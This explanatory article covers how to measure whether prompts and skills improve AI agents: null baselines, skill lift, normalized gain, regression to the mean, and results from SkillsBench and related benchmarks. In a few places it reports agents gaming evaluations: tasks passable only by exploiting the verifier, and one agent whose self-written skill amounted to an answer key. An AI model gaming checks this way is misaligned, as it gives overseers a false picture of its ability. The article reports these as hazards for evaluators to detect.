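# Measuring whether prompts or skills improve AI agents, and the role of null baselines in security evaluations

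## Agents, prompts, skills and the baselines they are compared with

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. People who run agents often give them extra written instructions, such as a standing prompt, a file of project rules, or a packaged "skill" for one kind of work. Many then report that the agent got better. Testing such a report means comparing the agent with and without the added text, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what "without" should mean.

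Suppose a programmer writes a skill for cleaning up old spreadsheets, and the agent solves 19 of 20 test tasks with it installed. The programmer then removes the skill and runs the same tasks again. If the agent now solves 10, there is strong evidence that the skill helps. If it solves 18, the evidence is weak, because one extra success in 20 could easily be luck. If it solves 19 again, the first score reflected the agent's own ability, and there is no evidence that the skill did anything.

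The second set of runs is a null baseline, in which the thing under test is absent or present only in an inert form. It measures the score the agent gets anyway. A null baseline can be built by removing the skill, which is the obvious way, or in other ways, because installing a skill changes several things at once. The agent gets new knowledge, but it also gets more text to read and may work longer as a result.

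### What an agent consists of

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that keep track of their state and pursue a goal over many steps, alternating reasoning with calls to tools. A language model only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to run the commands in that text and feed the results back. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used harnesses. The harness also manages the files the agent works on. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs tasks with and without skills, notes that the harness is also the part that finds and loads skills.

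*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together, so a score never measures the model alone. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. For example, a booking agent's transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

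The verifier, which Anthropic calls the grader, is the program that checks whether a run succeeded. The pass rate is the share of runs or tasks that the verifier marks as solved. Differences between pass rates are measured in percentage points (pp), so a rise from 50% to 95% is 45 pp.

### Prompts, instruction files and skills

A system prompt is text that the harness puts in front of the model at the start of a session. It stays in the model's context, the text the model can read at a given moment, and Badhe and colleagues count its full length as overhead on every turn. A typical example is a rule that all answers must use a certain data format.

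Instruction files do a similar job for a particular project or user. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, while Codex and the open-source harness OpenCode look for AGENTS.md. The harness reads these files into the context at the start of every session, so the model sees them whether or not they are relevant to the task (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *SkillBuffBench*).

A skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions. Some skills also include scripts or reference files. The format came from Anthropic, which released it in October 2025 and, according to a note in its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, made it an open standard that December. A skill differs from a prompt more in when the agent reads it than in what it contains. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a procedure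 for reworking components in React, a library for building web pages. The procedure is a skill if it is stored in a folder and loaded only when the agent encounters such code. The same text would be part of the prompt if it were pasted into the system prompt.

A prompt can fail a test because its advice is useless or because the model ignores it. A skill can also fail because the agent never opens it.

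### How a skill loads

Anthropic's official documentation, *Agent Skills*, describes three stages of loading a skill and measures their context use in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. At startup, the harness places only each installed skill's name and description in the system prompt, using about 100 tokens per skill. The body of SKILL.md enters the context when the agent decides that the skill fits the request, and the documentation suggests keeping it under 5,000 tokens. Bundled files use no tokens until the agent needs them. A reference document enters the context when the agent reads it, while a script runs outside the context and returns only its output.

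The documentation gives the example of a skill for handling PDF files. The agent initially sees one line of text about the skill. When a user asks it to extract the text from a PDF and summarise it, the agent matches the request to that description and reads SKILL.md with an ordinary shell command. SKILL.md mentions a second file about filling in forms, but the request doesn't involve a form, so the agent follows the main instructions without reading that file.

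Whether an agent uses a skill therefore depends at first on the skill's description, which may not exceed 1,024 characters. The model chooses whether to use the skill, but the harness determines which folders it scans, how it presents the descriptions, and how many of them fit. Dong and colleagues list these as points on which harnesses can differ, so the same folder installed in two harnesses is not quite the same treatment.

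Skills are mostly short. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a survey of skills for software engineering, found that the main file had a mean length of 2,078 tokens, with nine in ten at or below 4,150. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2026. About half were exact copies of another file in the collection, which left 1,877,981 distinct texts. They call this a lower bound, since GitHub's search does not cover everything and they could not see private repositories.

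Catalogues of skills have grown too. SkillsMP, a site that indexes skill files from GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026). *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP indexed over 4 million by November. It also reports more than 85,000 skills on the marketplace ClawHub and over 500,000 in the curated collection SkillNet. These collections overlap, so adding the figures would count some skills more than once. Some of SkillsMP's growth probably comes from indexing files that already existed, given how many Destefanis and colleagues had found by July. Still, developers copy skills between repositories without formal review, and a person choosing among them has little information besides the author's own claims.

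### The effect to be measured

An agent's success on a task varies from run to run. It may solve one task nine times in ten and another only half the time. The thing to compare on each task is therefore its expected success, the share of runs that would succeed if someone could repeat them indefinitely. Write μ₁(x) for expected success on task x with the addition and μ₀(x) for expected success without it. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, defines the total effect of an addition as

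τ = E[ μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) ]

where E stands for the average over a stated population of tasks. When the addition is a skill and the outcome is a pass, this is the skill lift: pass rate with the skill minus pass rate without it, for the same agent on the same tasks.

An agent might solve three tasks in 100%, 60% and 0% of runs without a skill, and in 100%, 90% and 0% with it. The differences are 0, 30 and 0 percentage points (pp), so the average lift is 10 pp. Someone who kept only the middle task would report 30 pp. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use to a reader who doesn't know which tasks it covers. The lift also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Dong and colleagues weight every task equally, so that a task doesn't count for more because it was easier, cheaper or run more often.

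The first and third tasks show two ways of having nothing to find. On the third, the skill does not help. On the first, it could not have helped, because there was no headroom, the gap between the baseline pass rate and 100%. Dividing the lift by the headroom gives the normalized gain:

normalized gain = (pass rate with skill − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

For the programmer who scored 19 of 20, if the baseline is 10, the lift is 45 percentage points out of a possible 50, a normalized gain of 0.9. If the baseline is 18, the lift is 5 points out of a possible 10, a normalized gain of 0.5.

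An average can also hide changes in both directions. A task is a gain if the agent solves it only with the skill, and a regression if the agent solves it only without the skill. Five gains and five regressions give a lift of zero, but the skill would still make the agent less useful to someone whose work resembles the five regressions.

A skill's lift may change with the agent that uses it and with what it is compared against. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) proposes a test for admitting skills to public collections. It defines lift for a fixed agent (a model, a harness and a configuration) and against a named comparator, which can be no skill or the skill already in use for that kind of task.

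Zhang makes a broader version of the point. Studies of "skills" make different comparisons, which the review calls treatment contrasts. One study switches a whole skill library on or off. Another swaps one component for another, such as a better search program for finding skills. A third changes the rule for when to load a skill, and a fourth changes what is in the library. These contrasts answer different questions, so a result for one can mislead when read as a result for another. For example, an agent may succeed more often with a better search program than with a worse one, yet do worse with either than it would with no library. Zhang asks that any such evaluation state its contrast and five other things: the tasks it covers, the outcome it scores, the spending limit, how it summarises the results, and the assumptions under which the summary describes cause and effect.

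The design of Dong and colleagues shows that the measured benefit of good skills can depend heavily on which conditions are compared. They plan to run every task in three conditions: the agent has no skill, has the right skills picked by a person who knows the task, or has to find the right skill in an installed library. The second result minus the first gives the value of the skills' content once somebody has chosen the right ones. The second minus the third gives what the agent loses by having to search, as a deployed agent normally does.

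### What has to stay the same

A difference between two sets of runs is an effect of the skill only if nothing else differs. Dong and colleagues hold fixed the model and its version, the settings that control randomness in its output, the cap on output length, the tools and their versions, the input files, the task prompt, the verifier, the folder layout, the task order, and the budgets for steps, time and tokens. They start every run in a freshly reset sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

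The task prompt must not mention the skill, because that would also give the runs with the skill a hint that the others lack. Memory must be off, because many harnesses keep notes between sessions, and a second attempt that can read notes from the first is not independent of it. If the baseline runs second, it may be the one that benefits.

Timing also matters, because companies change the models they host, sometimes under the same name, so a baseline from last month may come from a different model. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reuses earlier no-skill runs for part of its comparison and acknowledges that the model may have changed since then. Chettupalli and Dingari require both arms (the runs with the skill and the runs without) to run side by side, in identical sandboxes and in random order. They also require that any rule for discarding runs be blind to the arm.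 A crashed server or a refused licence is a fair reason to discard a run, but a researcher who looks harder for such reasons when the skill has failed will make the skill look more effective than it is.

Budgets need the most care, because agents with the same limit may use different amounts of it. If two agents are each allowed 50 steps, one with a long checklist may use 40 while the other stops at 15. Whether that difference is a flaw depends on what the experimenter wants to know, and one of the baselines below is designed to address it.

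### Five levels between a skill and a result

Zhang distinguishes five levels at which a skill can show up in an evaluation.

1. Visible: the skill is among the candidates the agent can see or call.
2. Retrieved: a search program ranks it highly for the task at hand.
3. Loaded: its body enters the context, or its code runs.
4. Followed: what the agent does next depends on the content.
5. Outcome: the task succeeds or fails, at some cost in money, time and risk.

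This order is typical but not fixed. In Claude Code, the agent sees the skill descriptions from the start, so it doesn't need a separate search step. In a system with a large library, the search comes first and produces the short list that the agent sees. An agent working through many steps may repeat the sequence at each one.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. An agent can see a skill listed among fifty others and never pick it, and Destefanis and colleagues note that a vague description may be enough to cause this. A search program can rank the right skill first, but the agent may still not open it. An agent that opens the skill may follow only half the procedure, and unclear wording can cause this without producing an error message. An agent can also follow a skill exactly and still fail because the advice was wrong or did not address the hard part of the task.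 Finally, as at the start of this section's example, an agent can follow the skill and succeed when it would have succeeded without it.

A score alone is therefore a poor guide to what needs fixing. The skill needs a better description if a run failed because the agent never chose it, and better content if the agent used it and still failed. So Dong and colleagues record which skills the harness offered, which ones the agent loaded and which it invoked, along with the full log of actions. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* is similarly strict about the third level, counting a skill as read only when the software opens it.

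Skill descriptions are part of the prompt, so they can change what a model does even if it never opens a skill. Zhang offers a thought experiment in which the descriptions improve every task while the skill bodies are worthless. Comparing runs with and without the skill library would show an improvement, but it would be wrong to credit the bodies. Separating the two effects requires another arm in which the agent can see the descriptions but cannot open the skills. Comparing only the runs in which the agent chose to open a skill would not separate them, because that choice may depend on how the run was going.

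### The null baselines

In a **no-skill baseline**, the same agent attempts the same tasks without the skill or prompt, to check whether the model could already do the work. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) instead leaves the skill installed, tells the agent not to open it, and counts any access as a failure of the condition. This baseline is slightly different because the prohibition is itself an extra instruction and the agent may still see that a skill exists.

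A **placebo skill** is irrelevant text of the same length as the real skill. Giving it to the agent controls for the possibility that any additional text, whatever its content, changes how the model behaves. *SkillCenter* (2026) uses three fixed skills unrelated to the task, and *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) gives data-analysis agents a guide to office supplies. A placebo must not include general advice, such as checking work before finishing, because that might help with almost any task.

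An **equal-budget baseline** gives the agent without the skill as much computation as the agent with it, in the form of more steps, tokens or attempts. If the two then perform equally well, the skill's advantage may have come from the extra computation. Zhang describes a study of web-browsing agents in which Hajimiri and colleagues approximately matched the budgets by raising the plain agent's limit from 10 steps to 15. They also trimmed the page text it had to read. Zhang adds that a comparison with unequal budgets can still be valid. It helps someone decide whether to install the skill as it comes, including its overhead, while an equal-budget comparison helps them decide how best to use a fixed amount of computation.

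In a **repeat of the same setup**, the experimenter runs one configuration twice and counts how often the results differ, which gives the noise floor. An agent that solves a task half the time will give different results in half of all pairs of independent runs, even when nothing has changed. A difference between runs with and without a prompt or skill is therefore little evidence of an effect unless it exceeds the noise floor.

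A **plain-agent baseline** is a general coding agent that uses the same model as the specialised system being evaluated, but none of its specialised parts. It is useful when a claim concerns the entire system, including its harness and prompts, and there is no single skill folder to remove. Comparing the two tests whether the model and a few ordinary tools account for the result.

A **do-nothing agent** is a dummy that ends at once or takes no action. If it passes a task, the verifier can be satisfied without any work, perhaps because the condition it checks for already held before the run began. The dummy also exposes a flaw in safety tests that score only the absence of harm. They give it full marks because an agent that never acts does no harm.

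## Tasks the model already solves

Researchers who run a no-skill baseline often find that the agent already solves most of the tasks. Those tasks leave no room for improvement, so researchers cannot use them to show that a skill works, but they can detect harm if the agent starts to fail tasks it always solved before.

In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks that each come with a skill. The agent attempted each task once with the skill and once without, and each run was scored by the share of unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) it passed. Without the skill, the agent scored at least 90% on 37 of the 49 tasks. With the skill, the average score was 0.3 percentage points higher.

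That average reflects changes on only four of the 49 tasks. Three improved, by 18.2, 14.3 and 4.0 pp, all from baselines below 90%, and one fell from 100% to 80%. The skill for the task that got worse ended with a step for committing and documenting the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, it had gone on to test what it had written. This is a plausible cause of the drop, but the evidence is one pair of runs. A task that scores 100% in a single baseline run cannot score higher in the next, so random variation can make the skill look harmful on that task but never helpful.

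Solved tasks can also show when a skill wastes tokens. On 12 of the 37 high-scoring tasks, the agent used at least 1.5 times as many tokens with the skill as without it and scored no better. In the worst case it used 6.8 times as many.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports larger losses. Skills lowered performance on 16 of 84 tasks in an early version of SkillsBench. The largest drop, 39.3 percentage points, was on a task the model already did well, where the skill gave conflicting guidance.

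A task that the agent never solves, with or without the skill, also adds nothing to the measured difference. The task may be too hard or broken, or the skill may not address what makes it hard, and the score is zero in every case. But evaluators can identify these tasks only by running both conditions. A task that the agent never solves alone but often solves with the skill is some of the best evidence that the skill helps.

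### Skill lift and normalized gain in a worked example

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks. The agent always solves 80 of them, never solves 10, and solves the last 10 half the time. A skill raises the pass rate on those last 10 to 90%.

| Group of tasks | Number | Pass rate without the skill | Pass rate with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Solved half the time | 10 | 50% | 90% |
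| Never solved | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Whole suite | 100 | 85% | 89% |

The two measures from the previous section come out as follows:

skill lift = 89% − 85% = 4 pp

normalized gain = 4 / (100 − 85) = 4 / 15 ≈ 27%

The skill added 40 pp on the ten tasks where anything changed, but only 4 pp across the whole suite. The overall lift depends on how many easy tasks the suite contains. Adding another 100 tasks that the agent always solves would reduce it to 2 pp with the same agent and skill. The main reason to use the normalized gain is that it would stay at 27%, because the headroom would shrink in proportion to the lift.

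Normalized gain is also misleading because it counts every failure as room for improvement. If the ten unsolved tasks are broken, any skill could have added at most 5 pp. This skill added 4 pp, or 80% of the possible improvement. Adding 100 impossible tasks to the suite would cut the skill's normalized gain to about 3%.

Normalized gain is also unstable when the baseline pass rate is close to 100%. With a baseline of 98 passes in 100, one extra pass gives a normalized gain of 50%, one fewer gives −50%, and five fewer give −250%. With a baseline of 100%, the formula divides by zero.

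Education researchers met these problems first. The physicist Richard Hake introduced normalized gain in 1998 to compare physics courses whose students began with different levels of knowledge. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) examined the test scores of 4,551 students in 89 courses. It found that normalized gain favours groups with high starting scores compared with Cohen's d, which divides a change by the spread of the scores. Earlier studies it reviews differ on the direction of the bias. The paper also describes a variant called normalized change, which uses a separate rule for losses and so stays between −1 and +1.

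Skill lift and normalized gain can rank the same agents differently. In results from Li and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate rose from 26.9% to 50.1% with skills, and GPT-5.5's rose from 51.5% to 67.3% in the same harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the larger lift (23.2 pp against 15.8 pp), but GPT-5.5 has the slightly larger normalized gain (32.6% against 31.8%). Both measures are valid, and a reader can calculate either from the two pass rates.

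The order of averaging also affects the result. Li and colleagues calculate normalized gain for each combination of model and harness and then average the gains, which can give a slightly different figure from calculating the gain from average pass rates. Calculating the gain for each task before averaging would make a bigger difference. In the worked example, 80 tasks would have no defined value, ten would have a gain of 0% and ten a gain of 80%. The average over the 20 defined values is 40%, compared with 27% for the whole suite.

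### Two readings of a null result

The agent solves 19 of 20 tasks both with and without the spreadsheet skill. The skill may be useless, or it may be useful in ways the suite couldn't detect, because the agent had only one task left to improve on.

A harder suite of the same kind of work would help to separate these readings. The agent alone should solve perhaps a third or half of the tasks, and they should be hard for a reason that the skill addresses, such as mixed date formats or merged cells. Enormous files, for example, would make the tasks harder without testing a skill that deals with dates. If the agent still does no better with the skill over enough runs, the skill probably doesn't help. If it does better, the first suite was too easy.

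The easy suite still shows that someone whose spreadsheets look like those 20 tasks has little reason to install the skill, whatever its effect on other tasks.

It is hard to choose tasks that leave agents enough room to improve. *SkillAudit* (2026) had a language model read each of 226 popular skills and write three test scenarios per skill, meant to test abilities that the skill supplies and the agent lacks. Agents attempted each scenario once with the skill and once without it, and another model graded the results against a checklist. Even so, agents earned a perfect score without the skill in 24% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model and harness.

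*SkillLens*, an earlier, anonymous version of the same study, takes the scenarios where a skill produced no gain and groups them by baseline, the score without the skill. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, 92% of these scenarios had a perfect baseline and fewer than 1% had a baseline below one half. With the weaker GPT-5.1 in Codex, the shares were 68% and 14%. A null result is some evidence against a skill if the baseline was low, but not if it was perfect, because the score could not have risen. This version recorded losses as zero gain, so the skill lowered the score in a few of these scenarios.

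### Choosing and sorting tasks by difficulty

An experimenter can avoid some of this by running each task several times before testing any skill, to measure the baseline, but those runs cost money. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 75 healthcare tasks, reports that one attempt at every task with Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $354, so five baseline runs would cost about $1,770. A few runs also leave doubt about which tasks the agent always solves. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will pass three runs in a row 73% of the time, and will then appear to solve it every time.

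Researchers who measure a baseline can report the lift separately for easy, middling and hard tasks. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of skills for investment management, recommends this because any single figure for "skill uplift" depends on the baseline, which in turn depends on the harness's tools, prompts and turn limits. *SkillAudit* reports an average gain of 18 points for GPT-5.4 in Codex, but the gain varied widely with the baseline. It averaged 65 points in the 93 scenarios with a baseline below 50%, 27 points in the 166 between 50% and 80%, and 3 points in the 384 above 80%.

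The 65-point gain is probably too high. Each scenario had only one run without the skill, and that run's score both determined the scenario's group and served as the baseline for its gain. Some scenarios will have landed in the lowest group through bad luck and would have scored higher on a second run, even without the skill.

Headroom limits how much a skill can add but does not predict the actual gain. Under strict scoring in *SkillForgeBench* (2026), skills added 5.8 to 19.2 points, with larger gains for models with higher baselines (correlation 0.95 or 0.97, depending on how the baseline was scored). Under looser scoring, every model gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points. In the paper's interpretation, skills helped models build on competence they already had. A model may need some ability in a field before it can use advice about that field.

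Some researchers drop solved tasks. In the worked example, dropping the 80 solved tasks would raise the lift from 4 pp to 20 pp without any change to the skill. It would also remove every task on which the skill could only do harm. An experimenter can keep a sample of solved tasks to check for regressions and report those results separately.

Liu and colleagues apply this filter lightly, discarding a category only when every agent they tested passes every task in it. They keep individual solved tasks in other categories. This preserves variety but doesn't guarantee that any particular agent has room to improve. Opus 5.5 passes all six tasks that ask multi-step questions about patient records, so a skill for that category could not show a gain with that model. Li and colleagues filter more strictly. They reject tasks that show no measurable difference between conditions, so their choice of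 tasks depends on the effect they are studying.

For its general tasks, *SkillCenter* instead excluded domains in which the agent solved nothing without a skill. This may leave out domains where a skill could turn failure into success. In a separate set of tasks, built around conventions that only the skill documented, supplying the right skill made a decisive difference.

Another option is a subset of hard tasks, such as SWE-Skills-Bench-Hard, which has 70 tasks, ten from each of seven families of skills. The SkillRevise developers, whose method revises skills after failed runs, chose tasks on which agents did poorly both alone and with skills the agents had written, but gave no numeric threshold for "poorly". In *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three agents without skills solved 30, 39 and 29 of the 70 tasks. These baselines, between 41% and 56%, leave room for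 both gains and losses. However, a lift measured on hard tasks will overstate how much the skill helps someone whose work is mostly easy.

### Keeping tasks because the baseline failed

When building a hard subset, a researcher can make the mistake of using the same failures to select the tasks and to set the baseline. The researcher runs the agent once without the skill, keeps the tasks it failed, and runs it on those tasks with the skill. The baseline is then 0% by construction.

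Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and a skill has no effect on it. If the agent's first run fails, the task enters the subset. When the agent tries again with the skill, it still has a 50% chance of succeeding. The measured pass rate therefore rises from 0% to 50% on average, an apparent gain of 50 pp, even though the agent's ability hasn't changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, arises because the researcher kept the task on the basis of one unlucky run.

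The same thing happens in the worked suite of 100 tasks. On average, a single baseline run fails 15 tasks, namely the ten the agent never solves and five of those it solves half the time. With an inert skill, the agent would pass 2.5 of these 15 on average, an apparent gain of 17 pp. With the useful skill, it would pass 4.5, an apparent gain of 30 pp, of which 13 pp is real.

The remedy is to rerun the baseline after choosing the tasks and use only the new runs in the comparison. In the example, the agent would pass an average of 2.5 of the 15 tasks without any skill, and the inert skill's average gain would be zero. Requiring more failures before keeping a task reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent with a 50% success rate will still fail three times in a row on one task in eight.

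Tan and colleagues measured how large this error can be while comparing methods that rewrite a skill after the agent fails with it. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 failed 52 tasks with its initial skill. Each method then had several attempts per task to repair the skill, stopping at the first pass. SkillRevise appeared to recover 17 of the 52 tasks, and SkillPlumber, the method Tan and colleagues propose, appeared to recover 24.

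They then froze the final skills and ran each one three more times, along with the unchanged initial skills. The initial skills had by definition passed none of the 52 tasks before, but they now passed an average of 7.0 per replay and passed 11 of them at least once. The skills from SkillRevise passed 7.3 on average, so nearly all of their apparent advantage over the initial skills disappeared. The skills from SkillPlumber passed 22.0, a real improvement of about 15 tasks over the initial skills, down from the original 24.

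Stopping at the first passing run adds a second bias in the same direction. The researcher has already selected tasks that the model may have failed by bad luck, and now selects revised skills that may have passed by good luck. The replays correct for both biases.

### Low scores that are not headroom

A suite with a low baseline may have less headroom than it appears to, because an agent may fail a task for reasons that no skill can fix. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, audited the production records of the third version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks. Of 639 tasks with scores, 125 had no honest pass, meaning that no agent run had succeeded, not counting runs in which the agent was told to pass by any available route.

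They checked each of the 125 tasks in a fixed order. Did the author's own reference solution pass the verifier? Did failures of the infrastructure, such as the testing environment, account for half or more of the failed runs? Was there firm evidence that an agent could pass by exploiting the verifier? They then sorted the tasks into five groups:

- 78 were "certified-unsolved candidates", for which every recorded run of the reference solution passed and the other checks found no problem.
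- 14 had a broken reference solution.
- 8 had mostly infrastructure failures.
- 4 were passable only through an exploit.
- 21 had too little evidence to establish that they were solvable.

At least 26 of the 125 zeros resulted from a known defect, and it was unclear what another 21 meant. One task scored 0% because all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent did any substantive work. Another scored 0% after 33 attempts, even though it had a working reference solution and no such failure.

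Even the 78 candidates may not all be difficult. The reference solution shows that the verifier accepts one correct answer, but the verifier might reject others. The records contain only one run of the reference solution for 53 of the 78, so requiring at least two successful runs would leave 25.

The records of rejected tasks also show why a low pass rate is a poor guide to quality. On average, agents passed 17% of the time on tasks that reviewers rejected as ambiguous, 18% on those rejected as broken or unpredictable, and 64% on those rejected as too easy. A hard subset made up of the lowest-scoring tasks would include many defective tasks along with the difficult ones.

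Defective tasks can distort a skill's score in either direction. A broken task usually hides any benefit, because the agent fails no matter what advice it has. An ambiguous task can exaggerate the benefit if the skill supplies a detail that the task's author left out. If an exploit is the only way to pass, a skill that leads the agent to the exploit will look like an improvement. Measuring headroom therefore includes running the reference solution several times and reading some failed transcripts.

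### When a baseline expires

A baseline applies only to one model in one harness, and it goes out of date when the model changes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved 24 of the 75 healthcare tasks, while its successor Opus 5.5 solved 43 in the same harness. If a hospital had tested a skill by comparing Opus 5.5 with the skill against a baseline from Opus 5, a skill with no effect would have appeared to help the model solve 19 more tasks, a gain of 25 percentage points.

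A valid comparison can also become outdated when the model changes. If a skill had raised Opus 5 from 24 solved tasks to 40, that would have been a large improvement, and the hospital would have been right to install it. But Opus 5.5 would solve more than 40 without the skill, and those may include the tasks the skill helped Opus 5 solve. The old result is therefore weak evidence about whether the skill adds anything to Opus 5.5.

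The results in *SkillAudit* allow a rough check of what happens to the same collection of skills as models improve. The table's baseline and lift come from the study, and the normalized gain is calculated from them.

| Harness | Model | Score without skills | Skill lift | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.1 | 63.0% | 24.8 pp | 67% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 18.3 pp | 77% |
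| Claude Code | Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 20.7 pp | 59% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 16.4 pp | 82% |

In both harnesses, the newer model has a smaller lift but a larger normalized gain. The newer models failed less often without the skills, and the skills fixed a larger share of those failures. The smaller lift alone therefore doesn't show that newer models use skills less well. The larger normalized gain may partly reflect the bias towards high baselines that Nissen and colleagues found in student scores. The scenarios left after filtering also differ somewhat between rows.

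Security tests also get easier as models improve. Plain agents have improved on XBOW, a set of web-hacking challenges, and in one test of added skills on hacking challenges, the baseline was already 77.8%. Hard subsets get easier too, because their developers chose tasks that particular models had failed.

Once a new model reliably solves a task without an old skill, the skill can no longer raise the pass rate on that task, but it can still use up tokens or lead the agent to stop too early. A developer who changes models therefore has reason to rerun the tests with and without each skill, including skills that easily passed their first test.

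## Benchmarks that run the same tasks with and without a skill

Two benchmarks have included no-skill baselines on a large scale. Skills raise the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points in SkillsBench, but raise the average score by 0.3 percentage points in SWE-Skills-Bench. Both benchmarks check results with programs rather than language models.

### How SkillsBench works

Li and colleagues received 400 candidate tasks from 142 volunteers in universities and companies. Each task has a written instruction, a container (a sandbox packaged with the files and software the task needs), a reference solution and a verifier. A person must write the instruction, and it must not mention any skill.

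Li and colleagues scored public skills out of 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and chose the benchmark's skills from the top quarter. Those skills average 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

An automated reviewer built on Claude then checks that the skill does not contain the answer. It looks for file names and constants from the task, expected outputs, and commands that solve the task directly. For example, a skill may explain how to build a pivot table in code, but it must not include the totals the verifier checks for. Li and colleagues reject any task that fails this check.

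The maintainers also run several agents on each candidate task with and without the skill. They reject tasks that agents can solve without guidance, and in the contributor checklist they ask for tasks that are "significantly easier with Skills". They accepted 87 of the 400 candidates.

For the main results, every run starts in a fresh container with the same instruction and resource limits. The only planned difference is that the no-skill runs lack the folder of skills. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. Each configuration ran 87 tasks three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. A run passes only if it passes every check in the verifier.

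Even with matching containers, the no-skill runs could still include skills. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, audited the benchmark's code and public records. They report that OpenHands, the harness in 15 of the 18 configurations, has 48 built-in skills. It listed them in the prompt in 155 of 184 with-skill runs whose prompts the maintainers had extracted, and in four of six no-skill runs. The "no-skill" condition in OpenHands therefore often means "no skill for this task", so lift measured there is not quite comparable with lift measured in other harnesses.

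### What SkillsBench found

Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 percentage points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands) and 25.7 percentage points (GLM 5.1 in OpenHands). On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse on average with skills, by at most 7.4 percentage points.

The ten tasks with the largest gains account for about 46% of the total gain across all 87 tasks. They gained 67 percentage points on average, while the other 77 gained about 10. The largest gain was on llm-prefix-cache-replay, where the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

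The overall gain is too large and consistent to be luck. Zhang and Long reanalysed 8,769 public runs covering 83 of the tasks and found a lift of 17.6 pp. Thirty tasks showed statistically significant gains and none showed a significant loss. They counted runs that timed out as failures, whereas the official scores exclude those runs, according to BenchFlow's release page, *SkillsBench v1.1*. Excluding timeouts raises the pass rates but should have little effect on the average lift, because timeouts were about as common with skills (23.6% of runs) as without (24.1%) in the batch that recorded them.

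Many papers cite an earlier version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, which reported a lift of 16.2 pp. That version evaluated 84 tasks with seven configurations, and the average pass rate rose from 24.3% to 40.6%. The losses on 16 of 84 tasks mentioned earlier also come from that version. Its average lift is close to the current version's, but the set of tasks, the models and the number of runs per task all changed between versions. The lift changed more in some parts of the benchmark, such as software engineering, where it was 4.5 pp in February and is 11.6 pp in the current version.

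### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills. They gave an agent the task and Anthropic's official skill for writing skills, and told it to write a reusable skill without solving the task. A fresh agent session then attempted the task with whatever the first had written. In all three configurations, agents did worse with these skills than with none.

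| Configuration | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1 pp) | 61.2% (+18.2 pp) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3 pp) | 66.5% (+19.7 pp) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5 pp) | 60.8% (+24.8 pp) |

The transcripts only partly support the conclusion that models write bad skills. Li and colleagues read a small sample, chosen for its extreme results. In most of the Codex and Gemini CLI runs they read, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skill, so its content cannot explain those failures. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one sandbox, and on one task writing the skill took up the whole run before the second session had produced anything.

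Bad content did cause some failures. On a task to calculate the mass of a scanned object, the agent followed its self-written skill and treated the coordinates as millimetres, which made the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The maintainers later changed the verifier to accept that reading, so even this case is unclear. The clearest success was a form of cheating, because the first session had inspected the task so closely that the skill it wrote amounted to an answer key.

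The February version asked agents to write down useful procedures and then solve the task in the same session, and scores fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average. The size of the loss therefore probably depends on how the experiment passes the skill to the agent that uses it. Neither version found that self-written skills help on average.

### How SWE-Skills-Bench works

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from skills instead of tasks. The October 2026 version covers 98 public software engineering skills. The researchers pair each skill with a real GitHub project, fixed at one point in its history, and have a language model write ten task descriptions, which they call requirements.

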